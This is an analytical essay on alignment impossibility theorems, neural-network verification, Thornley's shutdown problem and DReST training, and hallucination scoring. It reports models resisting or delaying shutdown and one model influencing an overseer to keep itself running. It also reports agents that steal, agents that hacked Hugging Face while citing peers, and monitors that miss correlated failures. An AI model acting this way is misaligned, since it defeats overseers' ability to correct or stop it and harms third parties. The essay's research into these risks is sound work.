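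The conclusion can also be false. Suppose a system has one adjustable number between 0 and 1, and its error rate equals that number. Only the setting 0 is perfectly safe, and a random choice has zero probability of landing on it, but 1% of settings have error rates below 1%. One of Yao's conditions might exclude this example, because it bars the original argument from using the value zero. But an argument that meets this condition should already cover positive tolerances, which would make the theorem unnecessary.

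Yao's own simulation is evidence against the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. Yao presents this as support for the measure-zero results, but the share is above zero, and developers train their systems instead of choosing them at random.

Two of Yao's other proofs have similar problems:

- **Safe networks have measure zero.** The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change can always push a safe network below the required safety margin. If the required margin is 5 and the network's margin is 10, a small enough change leaves it well above 5, since Yao also assumes that the margin changes continuously.
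- **Hidden traps survive alignment training.** The proof uses cryptography to build a policy whose dangerous inputs are supposedly too hard to find. But the policy is catastrophic on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it with 99.9% probability.

### Are there two separate barriers?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of these properties:

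- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it never rejects an aligned one.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

The "semantic barrier" is that no sound and complete verification procedure can be tractable. The claim combines Rice's theorem, for systems that can carry out any computation, with Katz and colleagues' NP-hardness result for ReLU networks. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them and the barrier is NP-hardness.

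The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. A fast procedure can test only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system might match an aligned one on all of them. The barrier applies only if alignment is defined over more inputs than any finite test set can cover.

Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries an input in that range can't tell them apart.

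A verifier that can read the system's parameters doesn't have this problem, because it can see directly whether θ is 0.04 or 0.06. The proof covers only verifiers that learn about a system by trying inputs, although Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. This also undermines the claim that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, because a verifier that reads the weights could then quickly check the kind of property that Katz and colleagues studied. The barrier still limits outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a model.

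Agarwal also ran an experiment with a network that had two inputs and 32 hidden units. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each unit can take. It certified up to 49% of the region where the network was supposed to be safe, but its results were inconclusive for larger areas. Agarwal sees this as confirmation of the statistical barrier.

But interval bound propagation uses the weights to compute ranges of possible values rather than testing individual inputs, and it can fail because those ranges are too wide. For example, if a network computes x − x for x between 0 and 1, the method treats the two terms separately and gives a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Agarwal's network would be easy to check exactly. It has two inputs, so each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most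 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact verifier would need at most 529 small calculations.

### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have kept building verifiers despite the hardness results, and they compare them every year. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

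A tool earns 10 points for proving that a property holds or for finding an input that violates it. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and scores zero if it runs out of time, so giving up is better than guessing. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates tighter bounds than simple intervals do. If these bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases, such as a particular unit being on or off, and calculates bounds for each. The number of cases grows exponentially in the worst case, but good bounds can eliminate many of them at once.

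The networks range in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and many come from practical applications. Some control a simulated drone or steer an aircraft along a taxiway, and others predict when aircraft parts will wear out. The largest, VGG-16, classifies photographs, and the tools try to prove that small changes to some or all of a photograph's pixels won't change its classification.

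These networks are still much smaller than the most advanced AI models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Modern language models are transformers, and the competition's two image transformers have only two and three layers because the organisers of that test considered larger ones too difficult. The two transformers classify small pictures into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. For each picture, the tools have 100 seconds to prove that changing every colour value by up to 1/255 of its range won't change the classification.

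Even these proofs may not quite apply to the network that runs on a computer, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In earlier competitions, one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to a slightly relaxed version, and the judges could in principle have had to accept both answers. The 2026 rules removed that contradiction, but Ladner and colleagues say that the answer in borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

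Expanding what the tools can prove is probably harder than making them work on larger models. Each property in the competition is a precise statement about numbers. Proving that a label won't change doesn't show that the label is correct, and nobody has a comparable formula for whether an answer deceives its reader. Even with a much faster verifier, someone would still have to write that formula. Designers can already verify narrower guarantees about the ordinary software around a model, such as that an agent can't make a payment without a person's approval.

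### Results that rest on unproven assumptions

Many hardness results depend on unproven assumptions. Katz and colleagues' result assumes P ≠ NP. Others depend on cryptographic assumptions. One of these, a 2026 result by Sarah Ball and colleagues that Großmann cites, shows that for some language models no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Assumptions like these rest partly on long experience of failing to find fast algorithms, and in October 2026 two well-known ones turned out to be false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted standard hypotheses about two problems:

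- **3SUM** asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The new one takes about n^1.9992.
- **All-pairs shortest paths** asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

The practical gain is tiny, since for a million numbers n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n². But researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems had no substantially faster algorithms, and those arguments no longer work. The proofs connecting these problems are still valid, and now give faster algorithms for many of them.

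Anthropic's model Claude found the new method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with a different algorithm for 3SUM that is easier to understand. Experts' failure to find a fast algorithm now seems weaker evidence that none exists.

The refutations don't affect P ≠ NP or the usual assumptions in cryptography. Both problems already had algorithms whose running time was a fixed power of n, and the new ones only lower that power slightly. Cryptographers rely on problems, such as factoring large numbers, that no known algorithm for ordinary computers can solve that fast.

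Turing's and Rice's theorems need no such assumption, and neither does a 2026 result by Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues, cited by Großmann, that checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. Computer scientists have proved that no EXPSPACE-complete problem has a tractable general algorithm, but this too is a worst-case result.

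## Which impossibility results told alignment researchers what to build?

Rice's theorem shows that no checker can judge every program, but it doesn't show designers what to build. Some other theorems have been more helpful because researchers used them to decide which condition to give up. Elliott Thornley's theorems about shutdown led to a training method, and a theorem about false statements by language models led to a proposal for grading the models differently. Peter Eckersley used impossibility theorems in ethics to argue for giving powerful systems uncertain objectives, but his argument seems to have had much less effect.

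### Thornley's shutdown theorems

An AI agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it stays switched on. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, which might be 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. An agent that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers the opposite outcome. The conditions imply that the agent doesn't care about interfering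 for its own sake. The actions therefore differ only in the odds they give the same two outcomes, and the agent picks the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. The second theorem shows that such agents are hard to find if preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it ranks 3 facts in a short run exactly equal to 2 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one. So each short run can tie with at most one long run. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

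The third theorem shows that a patient agent may interfere with shutdown even when it must give something up to do so. Suppose an agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. It would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

For each condition, Thornley then considers whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether this would help. The table lists the six conditions of the first theorem, followed by completeness.

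| Condition | Meaning | Prospects for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | Some promise, but the known proposal has flaws |
| Backward induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead | The agent would be useless |
| Indifference to attempted manipulation | Interfering with the button doesn't matter in itself | The agent's aversion to interfering might be too narrow or too weak |
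| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference | Hard to see how this would help |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | Hard to see how this would help |
| Better chances | A higher probability of the better outcome is better | The agent couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Completeness | No two options are incomparable | Work in progress |

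Thornley found no condition that was clearly both feasible and helpful to drop, but he was already exploring completeness. In an online post with the same main title, *The Shutdown Problem*, he says he used a theorem to identify incomplete preferences as his proposed solution. The idea was circulating before the journal article appeared, since *Why Not Subagents?* describes it as part of his entry in an AI alignment contest.

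### What dropping completeness allows

Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and may still have none if the law firm offers another $100 a year. If they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra $100 would have made them prefer law. An agent whose preferences have gaps like this can prefer 5 facts to 4 in runs of the same length without having a preference between the short and long run in any of the 36 pairs.

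Thornley calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. POST is also easier to train than an aversion to interfering with the shutdown button. An agent might interfere by lying, making threats, copying itself or building a decoy, and researchers have no simple test that covers all of these, but they can easily measure how long a run lasted.

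In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST and some further conditions lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of facts it discovers, and it will discover 10 if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late, with equal probability. If it resists shutdown, it loses one fact in either case but raises the probability of a late shutdown to 90%. An ordinary maximiser would resist, because resisting raises the expected number of facts from 15 to 18. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities, so it compares 10 + 20 with 9 + 19 and doesn't resist. This protection depends on the agent losing something by resisting.

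### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

The training method, called DReST, pays an agent less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* introduced it with simple agents that collect coins in small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to deep reinforcement learning and language models. The agent plays a series of identical rounds, and in round i its reward for a coin of value c is

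λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most coin value it could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9, two lengths and an agent that chose the long run in all four earlier rounds, the multiplier in the fifth round is 0.81 for another long run and 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't remember the earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and collect as much as it can in a run of that length.

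Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, each with a button that delayed shutdown. Neutrality runs from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same episode length to 1 for an even split between two lengths. The DReST agents scored about 0.75, while agents trained in the usual way scored 0. The DReST agents collected 74% of the coin value available for the lengths they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the other agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness reduced overfitting.

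In one test, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, could influence a human overseer to keep itself running. The version trained in the usual way did so 91% of the time, and the version trained with DReST did so 47% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because the model had only two options, so one that had merely become more random would also do so about half the time.

The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test on two larger models. In that test, delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for every possible run length, so a neutral agent should never delay shutdown.

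| Model | Average probability of delaying shutdown, before and after training | Prompts on which delaying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

Randomness alone can't explain these results, because Qwen's average fell well below 50% and Llama's started below 50% and fell further. But 23% and 30% are still far from zero. The trained Llama also tended to avoid delaying shutdown even when a delay would have improved its score for every length, which the theory doesn't predict. All these tests used small models and artificial tasks, so they are only early evidence that the method could work on advanced agents.

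### Objections to the proposal

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them, by modifying themselves or binding themselves in advance. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves it worse off, so it has a reason to complete its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the claim that such agents must end up with worse results than they could have had. The agent can, for instance, refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. This shows that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without losing out, but it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

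Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents can be reckless. In one of his examples, an agent can make $1 for its user through legal work or $2 by stealing, and it makes another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the neutral agent steals because stealing makes a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as bad. That seems right for faults people notice in time, but some mistakes do lasting harm before anyone can react.

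A neutral agent might also arrange in advance for something else, such as a robot, to resist shutdown on its behalf if it receives good news. Thornley expects the resources this requires to deter the agent in most cases. Where they don't, he expects it to use the method that requires the fewest resources, which will probably be easy to spot. He makes a similar argument about agents that create other agents, although POST by itself doesn't rule this out.

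Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the first theorem supports fears of catastrophe. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences wouldn't be indifferent to defying it. Thorstad also points out how much instructions can matter. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of 13 models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

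This weakens the theorem more as an argument for catastrophic risk than as a guide to design. Thornley intends POST as a backstop for agents that haven't learned to care about what people want. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley co-wrote, offers a way to test more realistic cases. It inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and lets the agent verify who sent each request, so doubt about the sender is a less plausible excuse for continuing to work.

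Thorstad also objects to how much neutral agents give up. A perfectly neutral agent in one of these grids chooses a short run half the time, however many more coins a long run offers. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares runs only with others of the same length. Thornley argues that agents in the real world will rarely face this choice, because every option will leave some chance of each length, so they could still make long-term investments. But the theft example shows that ignoring the probability of shutdown can lead to large losses even then.

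### Must language models make things up?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower bound on how often calibrated language models hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible falsehoods. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often.

The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose a fifth of the facts in the training data appear exactly once. If you remove one fact at random, there is a one-in-five chance that it appears nowhere else in the data. By the Good–Turing estimate, from 1953, the probability that the next fact is missing from the training data is therefore also about 20%. A model that never produced new statements would give zero probability to things that turn up a fifth of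 the time, so it would be miscalibrated. But nearly all the new statements a model produces about strangers' birthdays will be false, because each person has one true birthday and hundreds of possible false ones. A calibrated model must therefore hallucinate at a rate of roughly 20%.

The theorem leaves several ways to avoid or reduce hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say that there is no statistical reason to hallucinate about systematic facts, such as sums, which a model can get right by learning a rule. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without a further assumption about probabilities, the bound is uninformative once the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. A model can also hallucinate less by being miscalibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in experiments that the strength of the relationship between rare facts, miscalibration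 and hallucination varied too much between models and datasets to give a precise formula.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing instead of declining to answer because most benchmarks reward guessing. A correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a wild guess can only help. They propose changing how existing benchmarks score answers.

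They would choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above 75%.

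Suppose two models can each answer the same 60 of 100 questions. One guesses at the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other declines to answer them. Under ordinary marking, the guesser scores 64 points and the cautious model scores 60. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses three points, so the guesser loses 108 points for its 36 errors and scores −44, while the cautious model still scores 60.

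The rule is consistent with the 2023 theorem. A model that replies "I don't know" to questions about strangers' birthdays isn't reproducing the statistics of its training text, so it isn't calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. It may still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense that its confidence matches how often its answers are right. The scoring rule requires this ordinary calibration, because a model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer when the threshold is 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

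There is little sign that benchmarks have changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which appeared two months after Kalai and colleagues' paper, lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Two months is little time to revise a benchmark, so the list mainly shows how much would have to change. The paper also notes that the people who compare answers for RLHF often prefer confident ones, and new scoring wouldn't remove that incentive.

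The same paper says that fundamental limits "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate". That claim is too strong if a system may decline to answer. A program that looks up questions in a list of verified facts, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never states a falsehood. It would be a poor chatbot, but it shows that hallucination is inevitable only for systems that must meet some other requirement, such as answering every question or imitating ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues got a practical proposal out of a similar result by asking which of these requirements people could relax.

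### Population ethics and uncertain objectives

In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley drew on impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. A version of an argument the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 compares three possible worlds. A welfare score of 100 represents an excellent life, and a score between 0 and 5 represents a life barely worth living.

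- **Small:** 1,000 people at 100
- **Mixed:** 1,000 people at 101, and another 99,000 at 1
- **Large:** 100,000 people at 3

Mixed seems better than Small, because the original people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. Large seems better than Mixed, because the same number of people have more welfare in total and share it equally. But most people think that Small, where everyone flourishes, is better than Large. These three judgements form a cycle, like the majorities in a Condorcet cycle, so no ranking can be consistent with all three. Philosophers including Gustaf Arrhenius have since proved versions of this result that rely on weaker assumptions.

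An AI system that maximises a single objective function must rank the three worlds, so it violates one of the judgements. Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision aids and autonomous weapons, shouldn't use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He proposed using either a ranking with gaps or a probability distribution over complete rankings, and proved lower bounds on how much uncertainty each must contain.

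For the three worlds, each complete ranking contradicts at least one of the judgements. If a system spreads its confidence over several rankings, the probabilities of contradicting each judgement must add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement must have a probability of one third or more of being wrong. Any two of the judgements imply the opposite of the third, so a transitive ranking with gaps can accept only one without contradicting another, which means leaving at least two of the three pairs unranked.

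Eckersley's argument seems to have had little influence on how developers build systems. Standard RLHF still trains a single reward function. Research on systems that are uncertain about their objectives has continued, but it began before Eckersley's paper. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described agents that treat a shutdown request as evidence about what people want. Cullen and colleagues' survey of earlier shutdown proposals doesn't cite Eckersley, although their own method also relies on incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends conclusions close to Eckersley's, but analyses games in which an AI assists a person and can block or cause its own shutdown.

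### Why some theorems led to a design

Thornley and Eckersley both gave up completeness, but only Thornley's proposal settles what a system should do when its preferences have a gap. His agents choose at random between runs of different lengths, and training can reward them for doing so. Choosing at random between Small and Large would be a terrible way to decide a population's future. It may be wise for a system to refer that choice to a person instead, but the person faces the same three conflicting judgements. Eckersley's bounds show how much uncertainty a system needs, but not how it should act on it.

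It also helped that both Thornley and Kalai's group could measure success. Anyone can record how long an agent ran or whether a model declined a question, and a reward or scoring rule can use that record directly. No similar record shows whether a system has the right amount of doubt about population ethics.

Thornley's theorems were useful partly because they list so many conditions. He says that the detail is there to guide the search for solutions, since an agent is certain to leave its shutdown button alone only if it violates at least one of them. Kalai and colleagues had an easier task because they wanted to relax a marking convention, which people had chosen and could change, though the organisations that run popular benchmarks would still have to agree.

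## Do these theorems show that alignment is impossible?

Thornley read his theorems as a list of conditions that a designer might drop. Other writers treat similar results as a verdict on alignment as a whole. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. No method can guarantee that every AI system will behave as intended in every situation.
2. So nobody can solve alignment.
3. So people should stop developing advanced AI, or put the effort that now goes into alignment somewhere else.

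Rice's theorem and its relatives support the first step, as long as "every AI system" means every possible program. The other two steps need premises that no theorem proves.

### Who makes the argument?

Yao makes the most sweeping argument that alignment is impossible, starting from what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because nobody can write down all the rules for behaving well. But a learner needs examples that show where each rule applies, and Yao argues that producing a complete set of examples would require already knowing all the rules. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, then presents five groups of theorems, described as an "airtight case".

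If the paradox showed that alignment is impossible, it would also show that networks can't learn to recognise dogs in photographs. Nobody can write complete rules for that task either, yet networks learn it from incomplete examples because they generalise. They still make mistakes, so Yao may be right that perfection is impossible, but that limit isn't specific to safety.

Two of Yao's other theorems also fail to show that alignment is impossible. The first is a counting argument. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 2^1024 different yes-or-no functions, so if only one of them is safe, it is about one in 10^308. But the function for whether the first of two five-bit numbers is larger is exactly as rare, and any computer chip computes it correctly. The second theorem is meant to show that for any list of alignment techniques, there is some system on which they all fail. This is false as stated, because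 one technique is to replace the system with a program that always gives a safe default answer, which works for every system. Such a program is useless, so a correct version of the theorem would have to specify how useful the result must be.

Later in the same paper, Yao writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility" and offers three options: limit what AI systems can do, accept a risk that nobody can fully measure, or find methods that make systems safe by construction. The third option would be pointless if safe systems were impossible.

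Yampolskiy is more consistent. In a September interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared controlling a superintelligence, an AI more capable than all people combined, to perpetual motion. Developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however much the AI improves itself and whoever attacks it. He said he uses his well-known figure of 99% for the risk of extinction simply to express this impossibility. His best point is that people have never made a safe human either, but a group can control any one person because humans are all about equally intelligent. That would no longer work against something far more intelligent than the group.

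Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems, and calls alignment "an important form of risk control". But Großmann objects to treating it as something to solve once and for all, because people disagree about what AI should do, and widespread use of AI may change the values by which they judge it. Großmann also argues that aligned systems can behave badly in combination. In a study by Shen and colleagues, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although the underlying models had all learned to follow the same written principles. Großmann concedes that none of the studies cited established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they don't test the claim directly.

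Contributors to online AI safety forums make a more modest complaint, that researchers assume alignment has a solution and rarely check. David Hilbert and others similarly hoped to give mathematics complete and provably consistent foundations, until Gödel proved that they couldn't. The contributors therefore want at least a few people to look for a proof that alignment is unsolvable. That seems reasonable, and some people are already looking. Brcic and Yampolskiy even call impossibility theorems the most prudent approach to long-term AI safety research. But the lack of a proof that alignment is solvable is only weak evidence that it isn't, since engineers rarely have such a proof before they solve a problem.

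### What would count as solving it?

Nobody has proved that every highly capable AI system must be misaligned, so the comparison with perpetual motion is inexact. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, whatever its design, whereas Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works for all programs.

Yampolskiy's standard of never making a mistake is also stricter than necessary. A constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to near certainty over a long enough time. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all future years is below 2%, even though no year is perfectly safe. Yampolskiy expects control to get harder as AI improves, and he may well be right, but that is a forecast about technology, not a theorem. His survey with Brcic concluded that probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

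Yao tries to show that no error rate above zero is acceptable, using a principle from safety engineering. The more people an accident could kill, the rarer it must be for society to accept the risk. As an AI's capability grows without limit, so does the damage it could do, and the acceptable error rate approaches zero. This limit follows from Yao's assumptions, but any actual system has finite capability, so its acceptable error rate is above zero, though perhaps only slightly.

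### How much would people and machines have to tell each other?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies a different kind of limit. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1, and the agents have different beliefs about which states are likely. They count as aligned when, with high probability, every two of them estimate the average score on each objective to within ε of each other. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and beliefs, any method of reaching agreement must exchange at least on the order of

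M × N² × log(1/ε) bits,

even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

With 1,000 agents, 100 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives, up to a constant factor, about 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes, which is roughly the size of a short video. The bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so it becomes prohibitive only if that number is astronomical, for instance if people had a separate value for every possible state of the world. The theorem doesn't establish whether human values are like that. Its definition of alignment is also demanding, because two humans who disagree count as a failure of alignment.

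In a second result, Nayebi shows that when two agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, the difference between those beliefs can be so small that finding it takes exponentially many samples. In a task with 50 possible states, the difference could be about e^−50, and finding it would take about 5 × 10^21 samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". But a difference that small can change the average score on an objective by at most about 2 × 10^−22, so missing it matters only if the tolerance is that tiny, which would make sense only if the rare state were catastrophic. And, as with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, an AI will not necessarily exploit a flaw that testers miss.

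Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need around 10^(10^13.28) steps to agree about a single task, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound on the running time of one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), gave a figure with an exponent of 26 billion for the same example. In the published version the exponent is about 19 trillion, although the task is no harder.

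Nayebi argues that the bounds don't rule out alignment and, unlike Yao, uses them mainly to decide what to build. Since alignment gets harder as objectives are added, Nayebi recommends that developers choose a few that nearly everyone accepts. Since developers can't test every state, they should concentrate on the ones where failure would be most dangerous. The earlier version adds that models trained mostly on human-generated data may start with beliefs close to people's, which reduces how much the two sides have to communicate. In follow-up work, Nayebi proposes five objectives for corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. The objectives are in strict order of priority, with the AI's actual task last.

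### One chance in a million, a million times

The main objection to the second step of the argument is that a method that isn't guaranteed to work in every case may still almost never fail in practice. Großmann replies that "almost never" may not be good enough for a system that people use millions of times.

If each action fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−pn) when p is small. If p is one in a million and n is a million, the chance is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

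| Chance of failure per action | At least one failure in a million actions | At least one failure in a billion actions |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 63% | Almost certain (about 1,000 expected) |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Yao gives a similar example of a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions. It would fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. The arithmetic is right, but Yao counts every failure as a catastrophe. If one failure in a million led to a catastrophe, the same system would cause one about every 32,000 years. The true proportion is unknown and could be much higher.

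The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely for copies of a single model. Suppose instead that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of having a flaw that makes all its actions fail. Any given action still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but the chance of seeing any failure in a million actions is now one in a million, not 63%, and if one action fails, they all do. Real systems probably fall between these two cases. One agent's misbehaviour can make another's more likely, as it did in a 2026 incident Großmann describes, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task but carried on, and one of its stated reasons was "peers doing it".

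Correlation also determines how much a second layer of protection helps. A monitor that misses a random 1% of failures would cut the 63% risk to about 1%. But a monitor built from the same model might miss the very failures it is meant to catch, and then the risk would hardly change.

Developers can try to estimate such risks before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each of a limited set of test questions is to produce a harmful response, then uses extreme value statistics to forecast the risk across a much larger number of questions. The forecasts depend on future questions resembling the test questions, which is often a fair assumption about ordinary users but not about attackers.

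### Attackers and failures that nobody can undo

If one input in a billion is unsafe, ordinary users will rarely encounter it. But an attacker needs to find it only once and can then reuse or publish it. A capable AI with the wrong goal might also search for such inputs, and Yao adds that a single failure could do damage that leaves no second chance. This is the best reason to care about worst cases, and the small failure rates in the table don't address it because they measure failures on inputs that arrive by chance.

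Even so, the hardness theorems strengthen this reply less than they seem to. If a verifier can't find an unsafe input in any reasonable time, an attacker searching for it faces the same difficulty, unless the attacker has extra knowledge, for example from having planted the flaw. Researchers have to find out by experiment how often attackers succeed in practice.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains why safety research also needs different evidence. Most AI research tries to show what a system can do and reports its average performance, whereas safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do and put a limit on the worst outcome. A score of 99.9% would be excellent in most AI research, but a safety researcher would be interested in the other 0.1%. Navaie argues that the evidence for a safety claim should get stronger as the possible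 failure gets more severe and harder to reverse. Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours illustrates the principle, but Navaie doesn't propose it as a target for AI, which lacks the accident statistics and stable conditions needed to set one.

Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system. He proposes a code of research practice that makes safety claims easier to check, much as clinical trials make claims about medicines more reliable without covering every patient. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was very small, and Navaie coded the papers alone.

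A tolerance that is acceptable in fairness may be unacceptable in alignment. A five-point gap in false positive rates harms people, some of whom lose months of freedom. But a court that handles ten times as many cases can reasonably keep the same tolerance, and officials can measure the gap every year and change the cut-off if it grows. When a failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the tolerance has to cover every action the system will ever take, so the acceptable failure rate per action shrinks as the number of actions grows. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a million independent actions requires a failure rate of no more than about one in a hundred million per action.

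Many uses of AI are like the court, in that mistakes can be corrected afterwards. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong delivery date once in a thousand conversations, someone will notice and correct it. The same model would be unacceptable at that failure rate if it controlled a power station. Designers can therefore make a failure rate tolerable without lowering it, for example by requiring a person to approve any irreversible action.

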